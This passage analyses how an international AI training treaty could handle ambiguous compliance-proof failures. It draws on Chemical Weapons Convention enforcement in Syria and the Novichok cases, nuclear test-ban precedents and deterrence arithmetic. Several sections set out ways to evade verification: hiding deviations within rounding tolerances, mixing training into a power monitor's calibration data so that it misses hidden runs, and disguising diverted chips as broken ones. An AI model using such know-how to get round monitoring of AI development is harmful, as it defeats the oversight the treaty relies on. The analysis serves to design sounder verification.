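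Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out the penalties. If a state fails to correct a problem by the deadline the Council gives it, the Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights under the Convention until it complies. If banned activity could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the members. In cases of particular gravity, it must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

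Only the first of these powers lets the Conference impose a penalty by itself. Members can ignore a recommendation, and a referral goes back to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action. The Conference cannot authorise force or, as Syria Direct points out, expel a member.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask it to explain itself and must get an answer within ten days. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* from If Anyone Builds It, part of a draft treaty on AI, borrows this procedure but cuts the deadline to five days because digital developments spread quickly. Under the Convention, a member can also demand a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors go at short notice to any site on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the Council can stop the inspection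 only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members.

On paper, this is a stronger right than nuclear inspectors have, but no state used it in the Convention's first 25 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but never requested an inspection. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would publicly clear the accused state. Some officials and analysts worried early on that the right would stop deterring violations if no state used it.

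The OPCW responded to ordinary lapses with help rather than penalties. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members had not submitted their first declarations, and the United States was late in declaring its chemical industry. The organisation avoided the word "non-compliance", offered legal and technical assistance, and set targets. Members took years to comply, and in 2013 some 97 still had gaps in their national laws. Trapp nevertheless judges that the OPCW managed compliance well until the war in Syria.

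### Syria's declared stockpile, 2013 to 2014

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) reports that Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under this threat and joint pressure from the United States and Russia.

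Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and that other members hosted the destruction of the chemicals shipped out in 2014. Those members took on much of the work and the cost. Syria gave up most of the chemical weapons it had denied having, without any formal finding against it.

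The Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118. It also decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria failed to comply or anyone in the country used chemical weapons. Goldschmidt had proposed a similar advance commitment for nuclear cases.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 the OPCW Secretariat listed 26 gaps and inconsistencies in it, and had settled only seven of them by 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the Secretariat now has information pointing to more than 100 others. Inspectors could verify the destruction of everything Syria declared without learning how much it had left out. A verifier who checks only registered chips would likewise not learn how many chips were unregistered.

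### Attribution, vetoes and missiles, 2015 to 2018

New attacks began in 2014, many with chlorine, which Syria could legally own for industrial use. An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission established whether someone had used a toxic chemical, but it had no mandate to name the culprit. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. In 2016 the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one with mustard agent.

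In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States asked the Security Council for sanctions on Syrian commanders and organisations linked to chemical attacks. Russia and China vetoed them. In Resolution 2118 the Council had promised measures without specifying any, so imposing sanctions required a new vote that any permanent member could block. The snapback later used against Iran avoided this problem because the sanctions already existed.

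On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed the use of sarin at the end of June, and the joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government on 26 October. Russia rejected the investigators' methods and had vetoed an extension of their mandate two days before that report. It cast two more vetoes in November, and the mechanism closed.

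The next large attack, in Douma on 7 April 2018, followed a similar course. It killed dozens of people, and a week later American, British and French forces bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, before OPCW investigators had reached Douma. In March 2019 the investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine. The OPCW did not attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023.

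*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection of one of its three targets instead of striking it. An inspection would have tested the suspicion about that site at far less risk, since Russian forces were stationed in Syria. But it would not have punished anyone for Douma, and punishment was one of the three governments' aims.

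The first strike did not stop the attacks. The OPCW later blamed the Syrian air force for dropping chlorine on Saraqeb in February 2018 and for the Douma attack. Reports of new attacks became rare after the second strike, but by then the government had retaken most rebel areas near Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much the strikes contributed to the decline.

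### The OPCW's own attribution team and the vote of 2021

After Russia's vetoes, other governments moved attribution to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its Conference voted to create an Investigation and Identification Team. The team could name perpetrators in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had established chemical weapons use and the joint mechanism had issued no report.

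Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Lataminah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and had hit a hospital with chlorine. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the Secretariat had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its first declaration, but Syria did none of this.

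On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW's political bodies. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the organisation had never before suspended a member's rights. France led the motion with 46 members' support. According to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*, 87 states voted in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions. Russia and Iran voted against, as did China, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and would have fallen four votes short if abstentions had counted as votes cast.

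No member could veto the penalty, and Syria was suspended within a year of being named as the culprit. But the suspension came four years after the attacks, and Reuters (2026) called it "largely symbolic". Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its duties. The governments that voted for the suspension gave up almost nothing by doing so, which may help explain why so many were willing. HSToday reported that the United States put the number of chemical attacks by Assad's forces since Syria joined at 50 or more. The Assad government never met the conditions for getting its rights back.

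### Syria since the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government accepted all the OPCW's mandates within months. Inspectors returned in March 2025. They have since visited suspected sites, interviewed former weapons experts and copied thousands of pages of records. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Even with the government's cooperation, the search has been difficult. The OPCW withdrew its staff for some weeks in the spring of 2026 because of security threats in the region, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them.

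Syria corrected its declaration in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions. On 9 July the Executive Council restored its rights by consensus. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances".

The conditions set in 2021 for restoring Syria's rights required the Director-General to confirm that Syria had completed all the measures demanded in 2020. They remained unmet, with 19 of the 26 gaps still open. The members avoided this requirement, as Abdulghany describes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Council restore the rights on the basis of progress, and added that the decision "does not create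 any precedent".

The leniency was sensible, because the suspension was meant to change the conduct of Assad's government and had instead applied for 19 months to the people who replaced it. But the members had made the end of the penalty depend on a technical test, then replaced that test with a political judgement. Parties to an AI agreement could do the same, with less justification, for a state whose compliance proofs still failed.

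In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction on Syrian soil since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were unfilled. The new government and donors are now responsible for the work. Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate of about €12.3 million in additional needs for 2027. In early November, a team found equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy* reports that Syria asked later that month for a timetable to finish inspections and end the remaining exceptional measures against it.

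Infobae reported that Russia backed the new Syrian government's steps towards disarmament, but Russia still disputed the old government's guilt. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes Russia's UN ambassador as having "reasonable doubts" about the findings against the former government. By then Syria's new authorities were treating the attacks as crimes to prosecute. Russia kept disputing the findings even after the government it had been protecting was gone, so better evidence probably would not have changed its position.

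### Sanctions after the Skripal and Navalny poisonings

In March 2018, Britain accused Russia itself of poisoning the former double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Russia denied involvement. British scientists identified the agent, and the OPCW confirmed their finding but did not say where the agent came from. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats in response to the poisoning, and Russia retaliated by expelling a similar number of theirs.

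American law requires sanctions once the government determines that a state has used chemical weapons. The government made that determination about Russia in August 2018 and imposed a first set of sanctions. A second set was due three months later unless Russia gave assurances and allowed inspections, but the government did not impose it until August 2019, so even a mandatory penalty depended on officials to carry it out on time. The European Union created a separate sanctions list for chemical weapons in October 2018, and the following January it froze the assets of four Russian military intelligence officials, five Syrians and a Syrian research centre.

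The second case moved faster. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020. German, French and Swedish laboratories identified a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed it in early October. Within ten days of that confirmation, the EU and Britain had sanctioned six Russian officials and a research institute. The United States followed in March 2021. No OPCW member asked for a challenge inspection, but later that year 45 members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

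These measures went further than anything the OPCW did to Russia, and governments could impose them without the Security Council acting or an international body naming the culprit. But they applied only in countries whose governments chose to join, and asset freezes and travel bans have little effect on officials who keep no money abroad and don't travel to Europe. The penalties for Skripal's poisoning did not prevent Navalny's two years later.

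### Did naming the culprit lead to punishment?

The cases differ mainly in the order in which things happened.

| Attack | Use of the chemical confirmed by | Culprit named by | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine attacks in Syria, 2014–15 | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | Joint UN-OPCW mechanism, 2016 | US and EU sanctions on officials, 2017; UN sanctions vetoed |
| Lataminah, March 2017 | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | OPCW attribution team, April 2020 | Suspension of voting rights, April 2021 |
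| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, June 2017 | Joint UN-OPCW mechanism, October 2017 | US missile strike, April 2017 |
| Douma, April 2018 | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, March 2019 | OPCW attribution team, January 2023 | US, British and French strikes, April 2018 |
| Salisbury, March 2018 | British laboratory, then OPCW | British government, March 2018 | Expulsions and sanctions, 2018–19 |
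| Navalny, August 2020 | Three national laboratories, then OPCW | Western governments, 2020 | EU, British and US sanctions, 2020–21 |

Governments used force twice, both times before any international body had confirmed the attack or attributed it. The most authoritative attributions led either to a vetoed resolution or to the accused state losing its voting rights in The Hague. Separating the roles had one clear benefit, since Russia could close the joint mechanism but could not stop the OPCW from creating its own team. The drawback, which Trapp describes, was that the Syria and Salisbury cases polarised the OPCW's political bodies and started a dispute over whether the organisation should attribute attacks at all.

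Defenders of attribution can reply that its effects come later. US sanctions on 18 Syrian officials in January 2017 are good evidence for this, since they cited the joint mechanism's findings. The EU sanctioned four senior officers that March. The OPCW also passes its evidence to a UN body that builds case files for prosecutors, and by October 2026 Syria held 18 suspects, including senior officers, for trial before a specialised court, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

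The link is weaker for the prosecutions. OPCW teams collect evidence that someone broke the Convention, but not the additional evidence needed to prove a war crime (International Peace Institute, 2017). French judges issued a warrant for Assad in 2023 over the Ghouta attack, which neither the joint mechanism nor the OPCW's team ever attributed to anyone. France's highest court annulled the warrant in 2025 because Assad was a sitting head of state when it was issued. The suspects in Damascus are in custody because rebels won a war. The preserved evidence may well help convict them, but any convictions would come after attacks that an earlier penalty might have deterred.

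## What should follow when a compliance proof fails for an unclear reason?

A failed compliance proof shows only that two records do not match or that one is missing. A disk failure at an honest company can cause this as easily as a secret training run can. The failure therefore establishes less than inspectors could in Syria, where they could establish that someone had used sarin even while governments disagreed about who had done it.

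### Innocent and guilty causes

Almost every way a proof can fail has an innocent version and a guilty one.

| Source of the failure | Innocent version | Guilty version |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A bug or an update changes how the code computes | The developer alters the monitoring software and calls it a bug |
| Arithmetic | Rounding differs between two honest runs | The developer hides a small deviation inside the allowance for rounding |
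| Records | A storage fault destroys a checkpoint | The developer deletes the checkpoint that would expose it |
| Chips | A chip breaks or disappears in transit | The owner moves it to a secret site and reports it destroyed |
| Verifier | The verifier's reference measurements are incomplete | Someone tampers with the verifier's equipment to hide a violation or invent one |
| Declaration | Staff mislabel an experiment | The developer conceals a forbidden run |

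The checks themselves rarely show whether a failure was deliberate or accidental. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes an audit for fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced. The audit rejects a run with missing records or a missing checkpoint, just as it rejects one with edited records. That is the right design, because a developer could otherwise escape detection by deleting incriminating evidence. But the auditor can't tell from the rejection whether the developer deleted the missing data on purpose or lost it by accident.

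A compromised verifier is especially hard to rule out, because both sides depend on the same equipment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a monitoring device with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs. The device would lock down if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could falsify a result alone. But a mismatch wouldn't show which processor was at fault, and each bloc would suspect the other's.

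### Soundness and completeness

Cryptographers describe a proof system's reliability by its completeness and soundness. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement will convince the verifier with probability at least 1 − c, so c limits the rate of false alarms. Soundness means a dishonest prover with a false statement will convince the verifier with probability at most ε, whatever it tries, so ε limits the rate of missed violations. In a good cryptographic proof, both c and ε are extremely small.

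These guarantees apply to a mathematical statement, but a rule about AI training governs what people do with machines. Soundness doesn't cover the truth of the inputs, so a developer can leave half of its chips out of a declaration and still pass. It doesn't cover the hardware either. If a chip makes an arithmetic error, an honest developer's statement will be false, and the proof should fail. Attackers with physical access to secure chips have also sometimes defeated the features that authenticate the chips' records.

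Schemes that save effort by proving only part of a computation leave a further gap. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) works this out for a system that splits a language model's computation into pieces and proves a random selection of them. The chance of accepting a false record is at most

q + ε, with q = C(M − b, n) / C(M, n),

plus an allowance for any bias in the sampling. Here M is the number of pieces in the draw, b the number that are wrong, n the number the verifier selects, and C(M, n) the number of ways to choose n pieces from M. In the plan for a model with 70 billion parameters, M was 161 and n was 3. A single wrong piece would therefore escape selection about 98% of the time, however small ε is.

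### How often does honest work fail a check?

Training is hard to check by recomputing it. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare against. Shavit's scheme avoids this problem by requiring the developer to record the random seed, but a developer that loses the seed can no longer prove that it complied.

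Rounding can make a repeated computation give a different result even when the seed is known. Computers round the result of each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and AI chips often change the order of additions depending on how busy they are. Most recent measurements of these errors cover inference (running a finished model) rather than training. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times, with settings that should have produced the same answer every time, and got 80 different answers.

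Karvonen and colleagues' method fixes the random seed and has the verifier recompute each token (a word or part of a word). More than 98% of tokens match exactly. For the rest, the verifier measures the size of the disagreement and raises an alarm if the average over many tokens passes a threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method almost always detected, after 300 tokens, a provider that had compressed its model's weights to four bits each.

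The method detected deviations less well when its threshold had to allow for different kinds of honest hardware. For one of the three models tested, the wider allowance hid the smallest deviations, such as a slight change in how randomly the model picks its words. One honest software setup differed from the others about as much as a setup the researchers had classed as a deviation, so they left the honest one out of their main allowance. Whoever sets the threshold for a treaty will have to make the same kind of choice, and a state that uses unusual chips will want a generous allowance.

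The parties could avoid much of this argument by agreeing on how to compute. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact repetition of inference and a remedy for each:

- random choices in the code, which recorded seeds can reproduce
- models whose answer to one input depends on the other inputs in the same batch, which the verifier can handle by repeating the whole batch
- rounding that depends on the order of operations, which integer arithmetic avoids
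- numbers too large for the chip's format, which both sides can treat by the same wrap-around rule
- different rounding procedures, which the parties can standardise
- hardware errors, which usually disappear when someone repeats the computation.

Transient memory errors are rare. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most one to 30 per billion hours of a device's operation. If that held for AI chips, 100,000 of them running for 100 days would suffer about seven errors at the higher rate. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, so large training runs can be repeated exactly. For inference, *LLM-42* (2026) notes that two popular serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have recently adopted a deterministic method. Determinism can slow down the chips, but it would prevent a cheater from blaming a mismatch on ordinary numerical variation.

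A check from outside the chip has different errors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one using 23.4 hours of current readings from a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A statistical model fitted to the current during declared work (idling and two phases of inference) flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

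That is a good result for one chip, but 10,000 chips with the same false alarm rate would send inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The real rate could well be higher, since the final test included less than half an hour of declared inference. Kimpson also used a very small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector.

Kimpson found that the monitor could fail by raising false alarms or by missing training. When the reference recordings lacked an activity that the operator had honestly declared, the alarm was on almost continuously during that activity, so the verifier would notice the mistake. When Kimpson mixed training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed training instead. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 honest ones was enough to hide the hardest case completely. A verifier therefore can't treat the absence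 of alarms as evidence of compliance unless it regularly tests the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as a cheater's would.

### Ten false alarms for one violation

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If a check detects 99% of violations and wrongly fails one honest run in 1,000, then in a year with 10,000 checks and one violation, the 9,999 honest runs would produce about ten false alarms, and the violation would produce 0.99 true alarms on average. The chance that a failed check reflects a violation would be 0.99 / (0.99 + 10.0), or about 9%.

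A second check with the same error rates can change the picture completely, but only if its errors have different causes.

| Evidence | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that a failure is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 0.99 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Two failed checks with unrelated errors | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two failed checks, where one false alarm in ten has a shared cause | 0.98 | 1.0 | 49% |
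| Two failed checks, where all false alarms have a shared cause | 0.98 | 10.0 | 9% |

Rerunning the same software on the same kind of chip may only reproduce the same bug. A useful second check needs another manufacturer's hardware, software by another team and, if possible, a separate copy of the records. The third row shows that even a small overlap in causes makes the second check much less useful. If both checks use the same corrupted records, the second result alone will not reveal the problem.

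The answer also depends on how many operators cheat, which nobody knows in advance. If there were 100 violations among the 10,000 checks instead of one, about 91% of failures would be real violations. Two governments that disagree about how trustworthy the operator is can therefore reason correctly from the same failure and reach opposite conclusions.

Many calculations of how few checks a verifier needs leave out false alarms. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers a provider that cheats on one request in ten and a test that detects only 1% of the cheated requests. About 3,000 random audits would still catch the provider with 95% probability. This assumes the test never fails an honest request. If it wrongly failed one honest request in 1,000, an honest provider would also have a 95% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 audits. The verifier would have to count failures, because at least one would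 be likely whether or not the provider cheated.

### The missing chips problem

If a registered chip is missing from the data centre, its owner may have thrown it away after it broke or moved it to a secret cluster, and the empty slot looks the same in both cases.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and compare a data centre's expected power use with its actual use. The count reveals when a chip is missing. The power comparison can reveal extra chips on the site, but it won't show where a missing one went. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists violations that could explain the loss. An owner might divert chips from a data centre, in transit between sites, or from a destruction facility by falsely reporting that they had been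 melted down.

Chip owners could hide many false loss reports among innocent ones. Suppose an owner reported 2% of a fleet of 100,000 chips, or 2,000 chips, as broken each year. If half of those reports were false, the owner could assemble a cluster of 1,000 chips, enough to break the example rule within a year.

Aarne and Petrie propose two ways to make broken chips easier to account for. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and chips would log when they were switched off so that an inspector could ask the owner to explain any gap. Random inspection also helps. If a verifier tests a random share p of all chips, and n are compromised, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Aarne and Petrie's example, testing one in 1,000 new chips when 1,000 are compromised gives a 63% chance.

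Discovering that a chip is missing settles little, though, because every large fleet will have some missing chips. It matters more how many are missing and whether the owner can produce their remains. Such losses have been hard to trace without a treaty. Epoch AI, which has studied chip smuggling, is unsure how many of the chips reported as diverted or missing reached China.

### A graduated response and its cost in privacy

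An ambiguous failure calls for steps that resolve the doubt at the lowest cost in secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier start with a request for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive methods and, in an emergency, demand that the operator switch off its chips. A sequence for failed proofs could look like this:

| Step | What it can resolve | What the developer gives up |
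|---|---|---|
| Retry of the failed segment | Passing hardware errors | One more yes-or-no answer |
| Independent recomputation | Software bugs, rounding, a faulty verifier | Use of its data and weights on a second trusted system, and perhaps details of the mismatch |
| Chip sampling | Missing chips and tampering | The number, location and condition of its chips |
| Challenge inspection | Hidden hardware and false records | The layout of the site, working practices and possibly code |
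| Provisional restriction | Nothing by itself, but a suspected run cannot continue on the chips it covers | Little further information, but valuable computing time |

The retry has to cover the same segment that failed. In the example from *Seal, Then Sample*, a fresh random selection would miss a single wrong piece 98% of the time, so a cheater would usually pass the second test. The agreement also has to limit the number of retries. If a forged record had a 1% chance of passing each attempt and needed to pass only once, ten attempts would give it an almost 10% chance of passing.

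The loss of privacy grows quickly after that. A minimal compliance test releases a single bit, a yes or a no. Model weights or complete datasets can run to terabytes, so a verifier could receive much more than one bit about a mismatch and still be unable to copy the model. But Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or small amounts of training data. They suggest that if people rather than programs have to examine the records, the developer's own employees should go first, since they may already have access. The verifier's staff would read the code only if that fails, and the check would then no longer preserve privacy.

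Restrictions may have to begin before the investigation ends, because a large cluster could finish a forbidden run during a month-long inquiry. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator power off any hardware that monitoring cannot clear, with continuous checks that it stays off. But a pause costs an innocent developer a great deal, and a rival with influence over the verifier could provoke one on purpose. Compensating developers for pauses that uncover no violation would give the verifier a reason to use them sparingly.

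An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. More assurance usually requires more access, which exposes valuable information. Limiting that exposure leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps the verifier detect violations, but it also helps the verifier infer things unrelated to the rule. A long series of pass-or-fail compliance results could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and records of chip outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A log of failed proofs and retries would be the same kind of data.

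The article proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected party can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. It concedes that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture. The argument is persuasive for inspections, but it doesn't apply to every improvement. Deterministic computation, for example, would reduce doubt without giving the verifier more data.

### Is a failure a violation or grounds for inquiry?

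An agreement could treat every failed proof as a violation and leave the operator to prove its innocence. That rule would be quick to apply and hard to exploit, and it would give developers a strong reason to back up their records and test their software. But with the numbers in the example, it would punish about ten honest operators for each dishonest one. Developers would then lobby for wider tolerances, which would let more cheating through. Governments might also hesitate to enforce a rule that they knew mostly punished honest operators.

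The alternative is to treat a failure as grounds for inquiry and require the verifier to show that something is wrong. Kimpson takes this view and compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without implying a breach. The alarm in Kimpson's experiment meant only that the chip was doing something undeclared, and it also went off for harmless computing unrelated to AI.

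Carlson reads the nuclear standard as requiring that a breach be more likely than not, which gives a rough guide. A single failure with a 9% chance of reflecting a real breach falls far short of that standard, while two failures from independent checks easily meet it. To apply the standard, the verifier would need well-tested estimates of its own error rates, which it doesn't yet have for training on the scale of leading models.

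The inquiry rule's weakness is that a violator can exploit tolerated failures. One reader of a verification design that Naci posted on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a violator can cheat without evading the samples. It can keep its deviations within the normal range of noise and rely on the verifier learning from false alarms to dismiss anomalies.

An honest operator that goes through 10,000 checks with a false-failure rate of 1 in 1,000 should expect ten failures. If failures occur independently, the chance of more than 18 is below 1%. An honest operator would therefore rarely exceed a limit of 18, but a cheater with the usual ten false failures could add several real violations and often stay within it. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, to deter operators from building a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. That would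 deter them, but it would also mean knowingly punishing some innocent operators, which a court might not accept.

A better rule would shift the burden of proof as the inquiry proceeds. The verifier would first have to justify its suspicion with a second check that doesn't share the first one's faults. The operator would then have a fixed time to produce the records, the chips or access to the site. The agreement could treat failure to do so as a procedural violation, like a refusal, but with a lighter penalty. An operator should also be able to use each innocent explanation only once. If it blames a software bug, it would have to fix the bug, and if it loses records, it would have to keep a second copy from then on.

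This would still punish an honest company that had a fire in its storage room and no backup. That seems acceptable if the penalty is small and everyone knows the rule beforehand.

### Three nuclear precedents for deciding under doubt

Governments have had to decide before how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, as the War on the Rocks article recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union feared would be used for spying. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

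A quota of challenge inspections for AI would raise the same question. In the example above, there are eleven suspicious cases, of which one is a real failure and ten are false alarms. A verifier that could inspect only three at random would have a 27% chance of choosing the real one, compared with 64% if it could inspect seven. If an independent recomputation had already removed nearly all the false alarms, three inspections would be enough. Better checks can therefore make a small quota acceptable, although the size of the quota was not the only point in dispute in 1963.

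On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite built to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, over the far southern ocean. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded in 1980 that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, partly because the satellite's two light sensors had given inconsistent readings, and suggested that a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite. Many intelligence analysts disagreed and suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help. Both sensors were on the same satellite, so a meteoroid could have affected them together, and searches for radioactive debris were inconclusive. No government faced a penalty. The Carter administration also had political reasons not to want a finding against Israel, and the uncertainty made it easier to avoid one.

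The opposite danger appeared in August 1997, when seismic stations detected a small event near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before, and American officials, who knew of activity at the site, suspected a secret test. Seismologists then used data from several stations to locate the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. Within a few months, a panel of outside experts advising the CIA agreed that it had not been a nuclear explosion. The suspicion was reasonable at first, but it rested largely on the event happening at the same time as the activity at the site. A penalty in the first weeks would have punished Russia for what was most likely an earthquake.

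## Does near-certain detection deter if the penalty is weak or doubtful?

Even if better checks removed all doubt about which failed proofs were real violations, an operator who expected detection might still break the rule if the consequences were mild. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study of nuclear arms control for the American research institute RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He discussed four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

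Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?", as summarised by Roberts, was pessimistic about most of the penalties that might deter a violator. World opinion soon moves on. Sanctions work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured country may drop them to protect policies it cares about more. A violator that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction will go ahead even if it expects detection.

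Measures that only restore the earlier balance have the further weakness that a violator risks only what it spends on the attempt, even if detection is 99% likely. Before subtracting that spending, its expected gain is (1 − d) · g, where g is the value of an undetected violation and d is the chance of detection. This gain is positive for every d below 1. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In an AI agreement, one such measure would be for a government to resume its own large training runs after discovering a rival's secret run. Even that might not restore the balance, because the rival would keep its trained model and a head start of some months.

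Iklé expected more from punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. But the governments that punish make a "double sacrifice", since they must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. If governments had signed an AI agreement to avoid a race, they would have to threaten to start one in order to deter violations.

### From the chance of detection to the chance of punishment

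The economist Gary Becker put similar reasoning about ordinary crime into a formula in 1968. As Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, restate it, a violation pays when

g > P · F,

where g is the gain, P the chance of punishment and F the penalty. Rauhut and Junker treat P as the chance of detection, which makes sense in a laboratory where every thief whom an inspector catches pays up. For an AI agreement, P has to cover the whole path from the signal to the penalty:

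P = d · f · a · e.

Here d is the chance of detection, f is the chance that detection leads to a finding, a is the chance that a finding leads to a decision to penalise, and e is the chance that the penalty is then carried out.

Suppose f is 0.5 and the last two factors together come to 0.3. Nobody has measured these values for AI, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. The nuclear record gives little reason for optimism, since UN sanctions on North Korea's programme came more than thirteen years after the finding. The last column of the table shows how large a penalty must be, as a multiple of the gain, to make the violation no longer worthwhile.

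| Situation | Detection | Finding | Penalty decided and carried out | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5% | 13.3 × gain |
| Near-certain detection | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14.9% | 6.7 × gain |
| Near-certain detection and firmer findings | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 26.7% | 3.7 × gain |
| Reliable penalties only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22.5% | 4.4 × gain |
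| All three improved | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80.2% | 1.2 × gain |

Near-certain detection doubles the chance of punishment, but only to about 15%, and perfect detection would add almost nothing more. Making penalties reliable while leaving detection at 50% raises the chance of punishment further. This ranking depends on the starting point. If the verifier had only a 5% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the chance of punishment would be 0.75%, and near-certain detection would multiply it by almost twenty. Better detection helps most where detection is poor, but cryptographic checks work best on registered chips, where inspectors already have other ways to find violations.

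The third row shows the most a proof could plausibly contribute, because a proof can raise both d and f, but not a or e.

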